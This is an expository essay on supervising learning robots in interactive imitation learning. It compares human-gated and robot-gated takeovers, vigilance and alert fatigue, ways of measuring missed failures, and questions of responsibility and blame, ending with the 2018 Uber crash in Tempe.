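A robot-gated supervisor doesn't have to watch the robot, but at each takeover they have to understand a scene they have not been following. Afterwards, they have to find their place in their own work again. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system perormance* (2014) warns that automation can harm overall performance if it only makes an operator's load more diffuse, and argues that designers should plan the transitions into and out of automatic control.

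The time a supervisor has to respond depends on the task. Bainbridge considers manual intervention workable if the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response. LazyDAgger's assumption that the robot can pause is therefore a safety requirement, and the robot's request for help cannot replace an emergency stop.

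Infrequent requests also leave the supervisor out of practice. Bainbridge notes that manual skills deteriorate without use, particularly the timing and size of corrections, so a formerly skilled operator may make the process oscillate around its target. In imitation learning, those corrections become training data. Skilled operators in ROVE hesitated and pulled back at the start of their takeovers, and a supervisor who has not controlled the robot for a week could well do worse.

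Too many unnecessary requests create a different problem, *alert fatigue*, which is the tendency to respond more slowly or less carefully to alerts after many have proved needless. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes network security analysts who must investigate large numbers of alerts, most of them false positives.

As the learner improves, robot gates can drift toward the same situation. Suppose a gate requests help in 95% of the runs that would otherwise fail and in 5% of those that would succeed.

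| Share of runs that would fail | Requests per 100 runs | Share of requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 95% |
| 20% | 23 | 83% |
| 5% | 9.5 | 50% |
| 1% | 5.9 | 16% |

The gate is equally accurate in every row. Requests become rarer, but eventually most are needless, and a supervisor who has learned this may hand control straight back without looking closely. A designer can reduce needless requests by raising the threshold as the learner improves, but the gate will then miss more of the remaining failures.

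### Ten people and three robots

The ThriftyDAgger paper includes a user study that compares watching with being interrupted. Hoque and colleagues recruited ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no knowledge of robotics. Each participant supervised three simulated robots on the peg task under four methods, in random order, for 350 time steps per method.

Under the three robot-gated methods, participants played Concentration, a card-matching memory game. When a robot needed help, they heard a chime and switched to the control screen. Simultaneous requests went into a queue. When the queue was empty, the control screen went black and participants returned to the game. Under HG-DAgger, they had no card game and watched video of all three robots, taking over whenever they thought it would help.

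The table gives averages per participant. Completed tasks are totals across the three robots, and idle steps are the time each robot spent waiting for help.

| Method | Gate | Completed tasks | Takeovers | Supervisor actions | Card pairs found | Idle steps per robot | Time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThriftyDAgger | Robot | 9.2 | 7.9 | 179 | 33.0 | 25.8 | 365 of 626 s |
| HG-DAgger | Human | 5.1 | 10.6 | 198 | – | – | 533 of 793 s |
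| LazyDAgger | Robot | 5.1 | 10.0 | 220 | 20.9 | 37.1 | 415 of 610 s |
| SafeDAgger | Robot | 3.0 | 22.1 | 234 | 17.7 | 38.4 | 448 of 613 s |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80% more tasks and participants found 58% more pairs in the card game than with the next best method. Afterwards, participants rated each method's mental demand and frustration from 1 to 5, using two scales from the TLX questionnaire. They rated ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger about equally, and both as less demanding and less frustrating than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger. They found it cumbersome to track three robots under HG-DAgger. Under SafeDAgger, they often made little progress in the card game and felt that the robots kept asking for help in very similar states.

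ThriftyDAgger's lead in completed tasks is probably not due to chance. Its robots completed about four more tasks than HG-DAgger's, and each method's results varied by only about two. But robot gating alone did not produce the lead. Among the other robot-gated methods, LazyDAgger completed no more tasks than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger completed fewer, so the timing of the robots' requests for help mattered more than whether the robot or the human started the takeover.

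Most of the difference in card scores seems to come from free time. Subtracting steering time from session time leaves 260 seconds for ThriftyDAgger, 194 for LazyDAgger and 165 for SafeDAgger, so participants found about 7.6, 6.5 and 6.4 pairs per free minute. SafeDAgger interrupted them more than twice as often as LazyDAgger, but their pace was almost the same, which suggests that getting back into the game took them little time. A card game is easy to resume, though, and the same number of interruptions could disrupt someone writing a report much more.

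### What the user study leaves open

HG-DAgger's participants completed fewer tasks than ThriftyDAgger's, even though they only had to watch while ThriftyDAgger's participants also had a game to play. This difference in duties strengthens the throughput result but makes the workload ratings harder to interpret, because participants rated HG-DAgger without a second task and the other methods with one. The study also doesn't show whether HG-DAgger's participants could have done anything useful in the 260 seconds when they were watching but not steering.

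In the human-gated condition of the user study, people who had practiced only briefly supervised three robots. In the earlier peg experiment, one practiced supervisor watched a single robot, and every HG-DAgger training episode succeeded. The user study doesn't show whether its participants did worse because they had too much to watch or because they did not know what an approaching failure looks like. Testing the same people with one, two and three robots would separate the two explanations.

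The sessions were also short, at 10 to 13 minutes per method. In vigilance experiments, at least half the total decline comes within 15 minutes, so the study may have measured some of it, but not what happens in the second half-hour. The sessions were too short to show whether people begin to ignore needless requests. Either design could look worse over a full shift.

The user study ran in the peg simulator, which waits for the supervisor's key presses during takeovers, so the robots probably lost no steps even if a participant needed 20 seconds to understand the scene. The idle times in the table would then include waiting in the queue but little of the supervisor's reaction time. A physical robot would lose that time too, and it would lose more under robot gating than under human gating, because a robot-gated supervisor starts without having seen the scene.

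### How long a session should last

For human gating, the laboratory evidence supports supervision blocks of about 20 to 30 minutes, with short pauses within each block when the robot stops. Blocks should be shorter when failures are rare and fast. The vigilance experiments used duller tasks than watching a robot, so a team should check its own data, for example by comparing the share of failures that supervisors catch in the first and last ten minutes of a block.

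Showing supervisors the failures they missed is likely to help more than telling them to concentrate, and it takes little work because the recordings already contain every run that failed without a takeover.

Practice can also help. People who first trained with frequent signals went on to detect more, regardless of the later signal rate. New supervisors could therefore start with a weak learner or with recordings that contain many failures. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising the failure rate of a working system, because operators will stop trusting it.

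Robot-gated supervisors need regular time at the controls. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, which in imitation learning would also produce new demonstrations.

### How many robots per person

The user study gives a rough upper limit for robot gating. With ThriftyDAgger, three robots needed 179.4 supervisor actions and 7.9 takeovers in 350 steps. If each takeover also costs a switching latency of L steps, the supervisor is busy for this share of the session:

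**(179.4 + 7.9 L) / 350**

The limit assumes that additional robots need help as often as the first three. A step took about 1.8 seconds on average, so 10 steps take about 18 seconds.

| Latency L, in steps | Supervisor busy with three robots | Robots that would fill all their time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 74% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 96% | 3.1 |

The practical limit is lower because requests for help arrive at irregular times, and queues grow long when a supervisor is nearly always busy. At a latency of 10 steps, one person could supervise ten robots only if each robot needed about 60% less help, and even then the supervisor would have no spare time.

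Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023) gives ten or more robots per person as an example of what on-demand supervision allows. The evidence for this ratio comes mainly from the Fleet-DAgger simulations, whose programmed supervisors need no time to understand a scene. The physical test had two people supervising four robot arms.

Human gating has no comparable formula because the limit depends on what people notice. Results with multiple displays conflict, which supports starting with one robot per person and adding a second only if the share of failures caught does not drop.

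### What the supervisor should see when a robot asks

In the user study, participants saw a black screen until a robot needed help. This was workable for the peg task, where a single view of the ring and the cylinder probably shows most of what the supervisor needs. It would work less well if the supervisor needed to know what had happened earlier, such as an object slipping in the gripper or rolling out of view.

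Bainbridge's account of how operators build up a picture of a process suggests showing, along with the live view:

- a replay of the last several seconds
- the goal and how far the robot has got
- why the gate fired, for example novelty or risk in ThriftyDAgger's terms
- the action the learner was about to take

A robot's request for help should use sound as well as the screen. The National Academies chapter reports that people detect sounds more reliably than sights over a long watch, and that combining the two works better than either alone.

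After requesting help, the robot should stay still until the supervisor's first command, so that the supervisor can look before acting. The time between the request and that command measures how long the supervisor needs to understand the scene. If it lengthens over a shift, the supervisor may be tired or may have stopped taking the requests seriously. If it is long from the start, the display probably omits something the supervisor needs.

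## How failures go uncaught under each design

A *missed failure* is one in which no takeover came, or the takeover started too late for recovery. Missed failures arise in different ways under the two designs.

| Gate | What goes wrong | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The supervisor does not notice | A failure and no takeover |
| Human | The supervisor waits to see whether the robot recovers | A failure, with a late takeover or none |
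| Human | The supervisor reacts, but too late | A takeover, then a failure |
| Robot | The robot is confidently wrong | A failure and no request |
| Robot | The robot asks too late | A request, a takeover, then a failure |
| Robot | The robot asks when nobody is free | A request, a wait, then a failure |

The logs can be identical whether a supervisor never noticed a problem or saw it and kept waiting, so a team has to ask the supervisor which happened before choosing a remedy.

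### Why watching supervisors step in late

In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek had people supervise simulated cars in traffic and saw all three human lapses in the table. Sometimes the supervisor did not react in time. Sometimes they could see the car slowly going wrong and may have been waiting for it to recover. In other cases they took control too late to prevent a crash.

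The supervisors rated each delay on a four-level scale:

| Level | State of the robot at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | It has made a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown or a small drift |
| 2 | It will crash within 10 steps without help, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to finish the task |
| 3 | The run will end unless the supervisor acts immediately |
| 4 | It has already crashed, or the supervisor has control but cannot save the run |

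Only level 4 counts as a missed failure. The scale is coarse because people are poor at giving exact numbers. A supervisor can fill it in once all the runs are over.

Zhu and colleagues do not report how often each lapse occurred. They asked supervisors to tolerate larger mistakes as the learner improved, to simulate growing trust, so how much delay would arise without that instruction cannot be determined from their data. They did find that some delays occurred regardless.

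Waiting is sometimes the right decision. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, 27 people watched recordings of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Each person could intervene once per scenario by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation from that point and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered without intervention.

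Help from experienced and intermediate operators increased the area covered, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices were about as confident as experienced operators, rating their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average compared with 6.8, though only 19 of the 27 people gave a rating and only five of the 27 were experienced. In one of the four scenarios, the robot did better alone than with anyone's help. After another scenario, one experienced operator said the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient.

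In the scenario where the robot did best alone, it made a mistake near the end that only a few participants noticed and corrected. It chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter unexplored one. The mistake was not obvious, because the robot wasn't stuck and hadn't hit anything.

Even a single person's timing is inconsistent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of failed robot runs, five times each, and asked them to mark when they would take over. For both operators, more than half the marks differed by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. A difference that large can decide whether a rescue succeeds when a grasp is slipping. The operators had seen the videos before and were not controlling a robot, so timing is probably less consistent during live supervision.

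The *Q-OIL* data show that it is hard to predict when people will step in. Eight people familiar with remote control each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, for 24 runs in all. The researchers then tested three rules on takeovers they had not used for tuning. *Recall* is the share of real takeover moments that a rule flagged, and *precision* is the share of flagged moments that were real takeovers.

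| Rule for predicting a takeover | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress has stalled | 61% | 17.5% |
| The current action is poor | 45% | 11% |
| Random, at the observed takeover rate | 8% | 8% |

The rule based on stalled progress did best, but it still flagged almost five false moments for every real one. In simulated training, it ranked six learning methods in the same order as real supervisors did, so it may be a reasonable substitute for them when comparing methods. It would be a poor way to count missed failures, because they depend on exactly when a person acts.

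Timely takeovers don't always prevent failure either. In the same data, the robot ended 30.1% of takeover segments further from its goal than it started, according to a reference model trained on the task. Counting every prompt takeover as a rescue therefore overstates how many failures supervisors prevent.

### What the learner loses when takeovers come late

A late takeover can prevent a failure without correcting the error that led to it. Zhu and colleagues describe a robot that veers off its path toward a tree. If the supervisor steps in just before the crash, the learner is shown how to avoid a tree but not how to stay on the path, so it will probably veer off again and need another takeover.

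They measured this effect by using HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three datasets of equal size that differed in how late the supervisor took over. The humanoid is too hard for a person to control, so a trained program acted as the supervisor. It took over when the difference between its actions and the learner's, summed over recent steps, passed a threshold. Raising the threshold delayed the takeover.

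| Delay before takeovers | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4165 | 194 |
| Average | 3714 | 310 |
| High | 3343 | 323 |

The learner trained on the most delayed takeovers earned about 20% less reward than the one trained on the earliest, and its runs ended early about three times as often. The datasets were the same size, so the difference comes from what the takeovers contained. The programmed supervisor allowed precise control of the delay, but it was always competent once it had control, and people often are not.

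Long delays also undermine Expert Intervention Learning, because the stretch of actions it marks as bad then includes good ones. To address this, Zhu and colleagues' Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) uses the four-level ratings to identify which actions were at fault.

LfDI assumes that every action has a hidden cost, and that the supervisor takes over when the total cost of recent actions exceeds their tolerance α. The rating gives the value of α. Some stretches of driving can then be ranked against each other:

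- A stretch that led to a takeover at level 3 cost more than 3. A stretch with no takeover, while the supervisor's tolerance was 2, cost at most 2. The stretch that led to the takeover must be the worse one.
- A stretch that led to a takeover at level 2 cost more than 2. A stretch with no takeover at a tolerance of 3 cost at most 3. Either could be worse, so LfDI does not use the pair.

A network learns a cost function c(s, a) that reproduces these rankings. If C₁ and C₂ are the predicted total costs of two stretches, the model's probability that the first is worse is

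**P = e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂)**

With totals of 3 and 1, P is about 0.88. Training raises this probability for pairs in which the first stretch really was worse.

Rankings alone do not determine the costs well enough, so LfDI also adds random noise to the supervisor's recorded actions and trains the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. The learner then imitates the supervisor on the takeover data and minimizes the predicted cost of its own action in every recorded state. The predicted cost gives it a training signal for the moments before a takeover, when there is no supervisor action to imitate. LfDI can also learn from runs that nobody supervised, by rating each crash as level 4.

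Zhu and colleagues tested this with human supervisors on a simulated four-lane highway, where the car had to travel as far as it could in 500 steps. The termination rate, the share of runs that ended in a collision or with the car off the road, was 0.34 for LfDI and 0.85 for HG-DAgger. LfDI's car also traveled about 80% further. Expert Intervention Learning's termination rate was 1.00, which fits the argument that it goes wrong when takeovers are late.

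Part of LfDI's lead came from the unsupervised runs, which HG-DAgger cannot use. Without them, LfDI's termination rate was 0.50, still far below 0.85. The ratings also mattered, as the rate rose to 0.58 when the researchers replaced the supervisors' reported delays with the delays the supervisors had been asked to allow.

The highway was also the most favorable of the three driving tasks for LfDI, and it had over 2,200 takeovers, more than any other experiment in the study. The termination rate at a roundabout was 0.24 for LfDI against 0.36 for HG-DAgger, and at an intersection it was 0.40 against 0.45. LfDI therefore seems most useful when a team has many late takeovers and supervisors who can rate them honestly. It reduces the harm that late takeovers do to training, but it cannot undo crashes that happened because help came late.

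### How a robot gate lets failures through

A robot-gated system misses a failure when the robot is confidently wrong, meaning its action is bad but the gate's score stays below the threshold for requesting help. In AIM's simulator, for example, a car's networks agreed with one another while the vehicle ahead suddenly turned. A supervisor who relies on requests gets no prompt to check the robot in such cases.

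Failures may go uncaught most often when conditions change. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that uncertainty estimates can get worse on data unlike the training data, and that statistical guarantees for a threshold do not automatically carry over to a changed setting. A designer who sets a gate's threshold in one room should therefore check it again after moving the robot or changing the lighting.

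Failures go uncaught partly because no single score responds to every kind. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor with two detectors. One detects erratic behavior by measuring how much the learner's planned actions change over time. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is steadily doing something that will not solve the task. These two categories may not cover every failure, according to the same work.

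*VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines two scores, and only the combination was reliable across tasks. One score worked better when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on default movements that did not suit the scene.

A system that uses two scores can request help when either score is high or only when both are. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) checks for unfamiliar camera images and unusually varied planned actions. Requiring both warning signs greatly reduced false alarms and still predicted 91% of failures. Accepting either sign caught more failures earlier, and the paper suggests this option for settings where a failure could hurt someone or damage expensive equipment.

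Some failures would probably escape both a human and a robot gate. For *SAFE* (2025), people marked when they would have taken control in each failed run. Some runs looked plausible throughout and failed only because time ran out, so people marked those at the very end. The researchers think detectors also struggle with such runs.

### Requests that come after the last chance

A robot that recognizes its failure may still ask for help too late. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulator by saving the robot's state every 8 or 10 steps and restarting from each saved state several times. They counted a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least 50%, and the last such state in a run as its last chance to recover.

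In one set of runs, a vision-language-action model failed 66 times, each time by reaching its 220-step limit. Only 14 of the failed runs ever contained a state from which the model could have succeeded by continuing, and the last such state in those 14 came at a median of step 44. Where the robot later dropped an object, the last such state typically came 34 steps before the drop. A supervisor or gate that reacts to the drop would intervene too late for the model to recover by continuing.

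The result changed when the robot could also use a short scripted maneuver, in which it paused, sometimes released its grip, pulled back and tried again. With this maneuver, 33 of the 66 runs contained a recoverable state, and the median last chance moved to step 64. A human supervisor could probably recover from more states than a fixed script can. The last chance therefore depends on who or what is available to help, so a team has to measure it with its own supervisors.

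The alarms mostly came later than that. One monitor, which checked for a lack of movement by the robot's gripper, raised its alarm at step 133 on average. When the robot could only continue, every monitor tested was late in more than half the failures that had both an alarm and a last chance. But an alarm at a random time was also late in about 73% of such failures, because the last chance came so early. Lateness alone therefore does not show that a gate is badly designed, and a fair test compares the gate's lateness with that of random requests on the same runs.

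### Requests that nobody answers

A robot can request help in time and still fail because the supervisor is busy. Suppose it requests help 15 seconds before the last moment when intervention could prevent a failure, but the supervisor needs 20 more seconds to finish helping another robot, and so is free 5 seconds too late. A robot that can pause safely avoids this, but it sits idle while it waits.

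Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested how busy people respond to requests. Twenty participants supervised a four-legged robot exploring outdoors while they checked the objects it had detected. They helped by placing waypoints, and the robot did not learn from them. Each person worked for 10 minutes under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Requests per session | Requests followed by useful help | Area explored |
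|---|---|---|---|
| No requests | – | – | 569 m² |
| Fixed rule: the robot is nearly still or finds no new ground | 17.0 | 47% | 596 m² |
| Learned rule: the robot is struggling and help is likely to work | 10.7 | 63% | 678 m² |

Between 37% and 53% of requests led to no useful help, meaning that either the person did not step in, or they did and the robot made no measurable progress before the next request. The study does not show how many of these requests people ignored, answered too late, answered badly or correctly judged to be unnecessary.

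The robot explored least in the condition without requests, which resembles human gating by a supervisor who also has a second task. Participants said that requests helped most when they were focused on the object checks. This suggests that a distracted supervisor misses more than one who is only watching, although every condition in the study included the second task.

Jiang and colleagues also simulated an immediate response to every request, which they list as a limitation because real people may delay or ignore requests. They leave several robots competing for one person to future work. Simulation results for a robot gate with an always-available supervisor are therefore best read as upper limits on how many failures the gate will catch.

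### Why takeovers hide the truth

Once a person steps in, nobody sees whether the robot would have failed. If the run then succeeds, the log looks the same whether the supervisor prevented a failure or interrupted a robot that was about to succeed.

The share of impending failures that went uncaught can't be calculated from ordinary training data. The data shows the failures that happened, but it doesn't distinguish prevented failures from needless takeovers, so the total number of runs that were heading for failure is unknown. A cautious supervisor who steps in whenever the robot hesitates will appear to have rescued many runs.

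The only way to find out whether help made a difference is to let the robot continue from the same point without it. The tunnel study did this by running its simulator forward. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated states with and without help, and the robot explored 7.7 m² more with help, which is evidence that help at those moments was worthwhile on average. Nobody can restore a physical robot's state exactly, so a team needs some runs without takeovers.

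### Measuring what each gate misses

The following procedure gives both gates the same runs to judge:

1. Freeze the learner and run a fixed number of ordinary episodes without takeovers. Use a simulator, or a physical setup in which failures are cheap and an emergency stop is within reach.
2. In each failed episode, mark the last moment at which a rescue was possible. In a simulator, restore saved states and have a supervisor try to finish the task from each one. On hardware, reset the scene by hand, or have two people mark the recording separately without seeing when either gate acted.
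3. Let the robot gate run alongside the learner and record its requests, but do not stop the robot. Choose the gate's thresholds beforehand on other episodes.
4. Have a supervisor watch the same episodes and press a button when they would take over. The button does not affect the robot. Mix failing and sound episodes in their natural proportion, and keep the session as long as a normal one.
5. Measure how long supervisors need to start helping, and score each gate.

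Step 2 takes the most care, because the last chance to rescue the robot is not the same as the moment when a failure begins or becomes visible. *FailureSpot* (2026) trains detectors to find when a failure begins as well as whether the run fails. This is useful for judging a gate's speed, but a supervisor can often still rescue the robot after that point. It also helps to test many saved states instead of searching for a single boundary. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' more detailed test of 20 failed runs, the chance of recovery with the script fell and then rose again in eight.

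For step 5, let D be the time when the gate first acts, r the time the supervisor needs to respond, and R the last moment at which a rescue is possible. The gate catches a failure if

**D + r ≤ R**

If the gate never acts, D is infinite and the failure counts as missed. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) defines detection time for a robot monitor this way, and its false-positive rate is the share of successful runs in which the monitor fires. It averages detection time only over detected failures. A gate that detects only the most obvious failures could therefore have a low average detection time, and a team should report the number of missed failures alongside that average.

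Elapsed time can also make a gate look better than it is. In *RESCUE*, every failure ran to the time limit and successful runs ended sooner, so by the end a count of elapsed steps perfectly separated failures from successes. That count would be useless for deciding when to ask for help. Scoring a fixed timer alongside the real gates guards against this mistake.

A threshold's false-alarm rate also tends to change on new runs. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set each monitor to raise a false alarm in 5% of successful runs, but on new runs one monitor did so in about 7% and another in about 26%. Step 3 therefore uses separate episodes to set the threshold.

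### A worked example

In an invented example, a team runs 200 episodes without takeovers, and 40 fail. The supervisor and the robot gate judge the same episodes, and any takeover succeeds if it starts before the last chance to prevent the failure.

| Outcome in the 40 failing episodes | Human gate | Robot gate |
|---|---|---|
| Acted in time | 28 | 27 |
| Acted too late | 6 | 3 |
| Never acted | 6 | 10 |
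| Share rescued | 70% | 67.5% |

The supervisor would have taken over in 34 of the 40 failing episodes, but too late in 6 of them, which leaves 28 rescues. The robot asked for help in 30, but too late in 3, which leaves 27. With so few failures, a difference of one episode doesn't show that either design rescues more. Even for the supervisor's 28 rescues out of 40, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%.

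The supervisor and the robot miss different kinds of failure. Half of the supervisor's misses are late takeovers, which clearer instructions about when to step in might prevent. Most of the robot's misses are failures it never detected. Lowering its threshold for requesting help might catch some of them, but it would also produce more unnecessary requests.

The robot also asked for help in 24 of the 160 sound episodes, so 30 of its 54 requests were needed, or 56%. Whether the needless requests are acceptable depends on how disruptive each one is. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues considered a rule that stops the robot and restarts the task after every alarm, with a restart costing ten times as much as a typical successful run. Under that rule, even a detector that caught every failure could raise false alarms in only about 2% to 3% of successful runs before they became unacceptable. A needless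 request is much less disruptive if the supervisor just glances at the screen and lets the robot continue, so a 15% rate might be tolerable. The team should also count the supervisor's needless takeovers, since each one takes time and interrupts a run that was going well.

The count of 27 rescues also assumes that the supervisor responds in time. If the supervisor takes 10 seconds to respond, and in 5 of those 27 episodes the last chance to intervene came less than 10 seconds after the request, the robot gate leads to only 22 rescues, or 55%. The human gate's figure should include a delay too, but a supervisor who is already watching needs less time to respond.

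If the team had only used the robot gate in training and kept the log, the log would contain 54 takeovers, of which 51 ended in success and 3 in failure, plus 10 failures without a request, for a total of 13 visible failures. From this log, the gate's rescue rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 51 successful takeovers had been needed, to 51 of 64, or 80%, if all of them had been. Only the runs without takeovers show that the rate is 67.5%.

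The procedure requires more episodes as the learner improves. If only 2% of episodes fail, a team needs about 2,000 episodes to see 40 failures. It can collect failures faster by starting episodes from difficult positions, but the rescue rate then applies only to those positions. If the gate stayed equally accurate, the share of requests that were needed would also fall from 56% to about 9% because failures would be rarer.

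## Who answers for a missed failure

When a supervised robot hurts someone, several people may have contributed. They include the supervisor, the engineers who built the learner and its gate, whoever set the threshold for requests, and the manager who decided how many robots one person would look after. Before holding any of them responsible, people usually ask about control, knowledge and time:

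- **Control.** Could this person have changed what happened?
- **Knowledge.** Did they know what was going wrong, or should they have known?
- **Time.** Did they have long enough to act on it?

Time is strictly part of control, but it matters so much in supervision that it deserves its own line.

### Applying the conditions to each gate

A human-gated supervisor can reach the controls and is assigned to watch the robot, so they usually meet all three conditions for responsibility. The case for holding them responsible is weaker if the robot fails faster than a person can react, or if the failure comes late in a long session, when people reliably notice less, as the manager who scheduled the session knows or should know.

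A robot-gated supervisor may be doing other work, as the design allows. If the robot never requests help, the supervisor doesn't know to intervene, and the question of responsibility shifts to the people who built the gate, configured it and arranged its supervision.

| What happened | What the supervisor lacked | Who else to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Human gate: a slow, visible failure early in a session | Nothing | Usually nobody |
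| Human gate: a failure that took half a second | Time | Whoever relied on a person to catch it |
| Human gate: a failure two hours into a session | Perhaps knowledge | Whoever set the schedule |
| Robot gate: no request | Knowledge | The gate's builder and whoever approved the threshold |
| Robot gate: a request just before the failure | Time | The same people |
| Robot gate: the supervisor was helping another robot | Control | Whoever set the number of robots per person |
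| Robot gate: the supervisor dismissed a good request | Nothing, unless most earlier requests were needless | Whoever left the threshold too low |

It can be hard to tell who set the threshold. With ThriftyDAgger, nobody chose the exact value that led to a missed failure, but it was computed from a request rate that somebody chose. With AIM, a supervisor who took over late during the initial human-gated runs may have trained the gate to request help late, without knowing that the runs would be used to train it.

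### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that the manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does, but that neither can fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because neither can predict its future behavior, even in principle. In his view, society can either stop using such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

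Interactive imitation learning looks like a good example. The learner changes every time it retrains, so a supervisor who knew where the robot tended to fail may be watching a rather different policy after the next update.

But a team can answer for a failure without being able to predict exactly when it will happen. An airline answers for its maintenance even though it doesn't know which engine will fail. In the invented example from the previous section, the robot gate missed 13 failures in 200 runs. A team that knows this can't tell which run will fail next, but it can expect six or seven uncaught failures in every hundred runs. If it still puts the robot to work near people, it has made an ordinary decision to accept a known risk.

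This reply holds only if the measured failure rate is accurate. That rate describes one learner in one setting, and retraining the learner or moving the robot can make it obsolete. A kind of failure that no test included comes closest to what Matthias had in mind, but even then one can ask whether the team should have tested for it.

Blame is only one part of responsibility. Someone can owe the injured person an explanation or compensation, or have a duty to prevent the next accident, without being to blame. Matthias's argument is much stronger against blaming someone than against holding them to these duties.

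### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied high-profile accidents in complex automated systems, and the media coverage of them, and worried instead that the wrong person would be held responsible. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the system. Naughton, in *This morning’s Observer column*, lists the operators at Three Mile Island, a group of Air France pilots and the safety driver in Uber's test car as examples.

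Both human and robot gates can shift blame for a failure onto the supervisor. With a human gate, it is easy to say that the supervisor was watching and could have stepped in. A robot gate can be worse, because a late request may put the supervisor in control just as the robot crashes. A log that records only who had control at impact would then list the supervisor, even though the learner caused the crash and the gate requested help too late.

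Sometimes, though, the nearest human is at fault for neglecting a job they could have done, and a vivid metaphor can excuse them too easily. Knowing they will answer for mistakes probably doesn't make people watch more carefully, since exhortation did nothing for Mackworth's watchers. Blame may still discourage deliberate neglect, such as watching television on duty, but it probably does little about lapses of attention.

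### Experiments on who gets the blame

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how people divide blame between a human and a machine. Participants read about hypothetical cars in which a primary driver drove and a secondary driver monitored the primary driver and was supposed to correct its errors. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In every story the car killed at least one pedestrian.

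In a "missed intervention", the primary driver stayed on course to kill a pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing, so both made a mistake. A human-gated robot whose supervisor fails to take over fits this case, with the machine as primary driver and the person as secondary driver. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver steered into the pedestrian, so only the secondary driver made a mistake.

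Participants then rated each driver on a 100-point scale. Some rated the company instead of the car, and the analysis combines the car and company ratings. The first three studies averaged ratings of blame and causal responsibility, and the last two used blame alone. The table shows how many more points the human received than the machine when both had made a mistake. For the second and third studies, it includes only participants who read about shared control.

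| Study | Participants | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Four kinds of two-driver car | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. Shared control, with one-driver cars for comparison | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. A choice between killing one person and killing five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. The story presented as a news article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. The same article, shown to a representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The human got more blame than the machine in every study. In the fifth study, Awad and colleagues found the same pattern in 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups they examined. But the gap in that study was under 3 points, with the machine rated at about 66, while an earlier study in the same article found a gap of nearly 11 points among online workers. I would trust the direction of the effect but not the size of the early gaps.

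A person's presence also lowered the machine's rating. When machines filled both roles in a missed intervention, they averaged 68 points, but the machine driver got 57 for the same behavior when a person was monitoring. A machine driving alone got 76, compared with 60 when a person was monitoring it.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got far more blame than the other, by 64 points in the first study, and it made little difference whether the driver was a person or a machine. If a robot gate never asks for help, the public might likewise see the robot as the only one at fault, since a supervisor with no duty to watch has done nothing wrong. This is an inference, because the secondary driver had to monitor in every shared-control story, and no story included a car that was supposed to call for help.

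Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient with manufacturers when the driver and the car both make mistakes, and that regulators may have to set safety standards instead. They compare this with car design before the 1960s, when manufacturers had little liability for injuries to a car's occupants. They also acknowledge that their participants knew the stories were hypothetical, and that emotional detail and press commentary shape reactions to real crashes.

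### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of a modified Volvo driven by Uber's software. Her job was to watch the road with her hands over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take control in an emergency. This was human gating, whatever Uber did with the data from takeovers.

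| Seconds before impact | What the car did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down toward the center console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classified her as a vehicle | Was still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changed its classification repeatedly among "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other" | Was still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognized an emergency and held back braking for one second, without an alert | Looked up about 0.2 seconds later |
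| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software changed Herzberg's classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operators told investigators they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

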